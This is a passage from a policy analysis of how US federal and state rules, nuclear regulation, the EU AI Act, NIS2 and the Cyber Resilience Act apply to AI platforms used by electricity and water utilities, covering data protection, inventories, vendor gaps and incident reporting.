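Proving compliance is likely to be the hardest part. If the cloud company installs the patches and keeps the logs, the utility needs those records to satisfy an auditor. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, expects compliance to depend heavily on what the contract obliges the provider to do, preserve and disclose. A small cooperative that can't negotiate its contract could therefore be unable to prove that its service is secure, even if it is.

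### Protected grid information

Binding rules apply to the category of protected information that excludes single IP addresses but includes collections of them. Mejia's *Grid Transformation* names two standards, CIP-011 and CIP-004, that govern this information in the cloud. The utility has to identify it, protect it in storage, transit and use, approve each person's access and review that access at least every 15 months. When someone leaves, their access has to end by the end of the next day. The platform in the earlier example, whose index still used a contractor's January permissions in July, could put a utility in breach.

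Since January 2024 the rules have clearly allowed cloud storage. A person counts as having access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so a cloud administrator who sees only encrypted files doesn't count. An AI platform complicates this because it has to decrypt a document to answer a question about it. Confidential computing might solve the problem, but the utility would have to convince an auditor that it does. Energy Central reports that many utilities have kept this information out of the cloud because they lack clear guidance on the paperwork.

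These rules cover only high- and medium-impact systems. A wind farm's network diagram may have no protection under them.

FERC also has a category, critical energy/electric infrastructure information, for engineering details that could help someone plan an attack. These details are exempt from public-records requests, and outsiders who obtain them from FERC normally sign a non-disclosure agreement. A consultant who pasted them into a public chatbot could break that agreement. But the category mainly controls what government agencies release and doesn't tell a utility how to store its own copy.

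### Nuclear plants

The CIP standards exempt the parts of a nuclear plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates under its own cybersecurity rule. The shared platform's two customers therefore have different regulators, even if their data is on the same servers.

The NRC's 2009 rule, section 73.54 of its regulations, requires power reactor owners to provide "high assurance" that they have protected the computers used for safety, security and emergency response against cyber attack. The rule also covers supporting systems whose compromise could harm those functions, and it has no 15-minute limit. Each plant's licence obliges it to follow an NRC-approved security plan.

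The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to its cybersecurity rule recommends that data flow only outwards from a plant's most critical networks. A plant could propose another method, but once its approved plan includes one-way links, it is legally required to keep them. A platform that only reads exported data fits such a plan well, while one that sends commands to a reactor would need a different plan and probably a long review.

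Nuclear rules also cover some planning tools that the grid's security standards leave out. If engineers use software for a safety-related design calculation, the plant's quality-assurance programme has to cover it, wherever it runs. A surrogate model that occasionally makes large errors would have trouble meeting the programme's requirements. An assistant that drafts licensing documents doesn't have to meet them, but the plant is still responsible for the accuracy of the documents it submits.

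The research behind these platforms mostly takes place at reactors outside the cyber rule, section 73.54. The rule applies to nuclear power plants, so it doesn't cover Purdue's PUR-1 research reactor, where a cloud-linked AI moved a control rod. The Department of Energy authorises its own test reactors, such as MARVEL, so the rule doesn't cover them either. A platform design proved on either kind of reactor could need substantial changes before a commercial plant could use it.

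Safeguards information is the NRC's category for details of how a plant protects itself physically, such as guard deployments and alarm layouts. Anyone who reads it must have passed a background check and have a need to know. A computer that processes this information may not connect to any network open to people without authorisation, which in practice rules out an ordinary cloud platform. It is therefore sensible to keep the information off the shared platform altogether. Separately, US export rules can treat giving a foreign engineer access to reactor designs as an export, even if the engineer works in an American data centre.

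All of these nuclear rules may change soon. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. A plant should check the current text before signing a contract for a platform.

### New York asks what utilities are using

Federal rules cover little of an electricity company's customer service or local wires, which state commissions regulate. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission found that the extent of that use "remains unclear".

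New York requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses, along with its policies and procedures for them. Utilities must report twice a year and specify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

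The order's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it covers load forecasts, failure predictions and planning assistants. NERC's 15-minute test excludes most of these. A regulator could also identify from the inventories any utilities that use the same forecasting model.

Under the order, the commission will judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which gives it a good deal of discretion (Utility Dive, 2026). The order doesn't ban any use of AI or set a technical standard. If the commission finds a serious weakness, it can use its ordinary powers under state law to order reasonable improvements to a utility's equipment and property (New York State Senate). It also decides which costs a utility may recover from customers, so it could refuse to let them pay for a badly managed system.

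An inventory entry such as "Outage prediction, machine learning" doesn't show how much staff rely on the tool. It could describe one that nobody consults or one that determines where 200 repair crews go. To find out, the commission would have to ask what staff do with the output and what happens when the tool is down.

Connecticut may go further. In October its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. They want utilities to state each system's objectives and level of human oversight, according to the Greenwich Free Press article *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. Their request expressly includes outside vendors and forecasts of energy and water demand.

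### When the EU treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the act's preamble, such components directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't necessary for the system to function. An example is a system that monitors water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

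An AI that disconnects an overloaded line to protect it would probably be high-risk, while one that drafts maintenance plans probably wouldn't be. Whether an AI that forecasts transformer failures is high-risk would depend on whether the utility still carries out routine inspections. A provider can also claim an exemption for AI that only does preparatory work, but it has to document why the exemption applies.

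For a high-risk system, most duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning. For infrastructure uses, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to test the product before sale. The operator must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears dangerous. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

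A utility can become the provider of an AI system it did not build. If it gives a general-purpose assistant a safety function that the vendor did not intend, the provider's duties pass to the utility. This could happen if control room staff start asking a document assistant whether a power line is dead.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by the starting date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This gives vendors a reason to install platforms early and then avoid changing them, which is a problem for software that needs regular retraining.

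### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws apply whether or not the AI is high-risk. NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services, takes effect through each member state's own law. Several states missed the October 2024 deadline, so an operator has to check the national text. NIS2 covers energy and water companies that generally have at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage risks to all the computer systems they use in their operations, including planning tools. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures.

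NIS2 also binds cloud companies, data centres and firms that run IT systems for others. A European regulator can therefore investigate the platform's host directly, whereas NERC has to go through the utility. NIS2 covers nuclear power stations as electricity producers, but a member state can apply its own rules where national security is involved.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely, list their components and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

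Which law applies can depend on how the vendor delivers the platform. The Cyber Resilience Act treats software that a utility installs behind its own firewall as a product. It generally doesn't cover a service that staff open in a web browser, but NIS2 covers the service's host. A downloadable model that its developer gives away without commercial activity may be outside both laws, leaving the utility to check the model.

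### Small utilities and distant vendors

A local distribution company in the United States with a peak demand below 75 MW generally doesn't have to register with NERC, and many state commissions have little authority over cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Such a company can connect an AI platform to its switches without breaking any security standard. An outage at one of these companies would affect few people, but many of them may buy the same platform.

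Water companies have even less oversight. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, relying on its existing rules. Three states and two water industry associations sued, arguing that the agency had created a new duty without following the proper procedure. A court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October.

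The other gap in US law concerns vendors. CIP requires larger utilities to assess their suppliers, but NERC can't fine a software company or inspect its offices. NERC's roadmap found that perhaps nearly all new power stations allow remote access, in some cases by outside companies that aren't registered with NERC. A wind turbine manufacturer with access to hundreds of sites could do more damage than most utilities, yet the only security rules it has to follow are those in its customers' contracts.

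### Incidents that no form records

Utilities must report attacks on their more important grid systems within an hour of confirming them. The report covers the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got. Nuclear plants must notify the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on severity. Under NIS2, operators must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. None of these rules requires the operator to state whether an AI system was involved.

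Suppose an assistant tells an operator that a breaker is open when it is closed, and the operator notices just in time. The rules on cyber incidents and outages don't apply, because nobody attacked anything and no customer lost power. If the same assistant makes the same mistake at 20 utilities, each will treat it as a local problem. If the mistake had caused a blackout, investigators would probably have found the cause, but only after the damage was done.

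A 2022 US federal law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline, and it covers cyber incidents, not bad advice from an AI system. The EU AI Act comes closer to covering such advice. Once its high-risk duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have two days to report an incident in which the system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. That duty won't cover near misses or mistakes by planning tools that don't count as high-risk.

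The easiest fix would be to add a question to existing forms asking whether an AI system supplied information or took an action that contributed to the event. Staff won't always know the answer, but even rough answers could help a regulator spot a product that keeps appearing. Near misses would need a voluntary scheme that doesn't punish the people who report them, like the one aviation has had since the 1970s.

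### New rules or existing ones

Tong and Coleman argue that disclosure should be mandatory because AI is spreading faster than regulators can understand its risks. They cite a California utility whose AI reportedly forecast wildfires a tenth the size of those that occurred. The example supports disclosure, since regulators can't check such forecasts without knowing which utilities use them, but one bad forecast doesn't show that AI forecasts are worse on average.

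New York's commission makes a similar case, and its chair, Rory Christian, accepts that some uses of AI have already benefited customers. EU legislators went furthest by writing duties for particular uses of AI into law, but they then delayed those duties by 16 months.

NERC favours targeted changes to existing standards and warns in its roadmap against adding requirements "indiscriminately". It found that basic controls reduce nearly every major cyber risk to the grid. The Polish attacks support this finding, since the intruders relied on default passwords and logins without a second factor. A utility with a small security team might do more good by fixing those weaknesses than by writing an AI policy. Pendleton and colleagues also favour established practices.

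The Trump administration objects to separate state rules on AI, and a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. New York's reporting order seems an unlikely target, because it rests on the state's long-standing powers over utilities and doesn't restrict what AI developers may sell.

New rules also take a long time. NERC settled the scope of its cloud project in December 2024 and hopes to finish three years later, by which time vendors will have replaced their language models several times. NERC's survey listed "regulatory lag" as a risk, with the example of a utility that cancels a cloud security tool while it waits for guidance and then fails to notice an intruder for more than 200 days.

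CIP needs no special clause for AI that sends control commands, because a command to open a breaker is just as dangerous whether a person or a model sends it. But existing rules work badly for AI that gives advice, because the 15-minute test leaves out tools that influence decisions over days or months. Applying every CIP requirement to those tools would be excessive, since load-forecasting software, for example, doesn't need a guarded server room. A lighter duty to list such tools, test them after each model change and report serious errors would close most of the gap. New York's inventories should give a first indication of how many tools this duty would cover.
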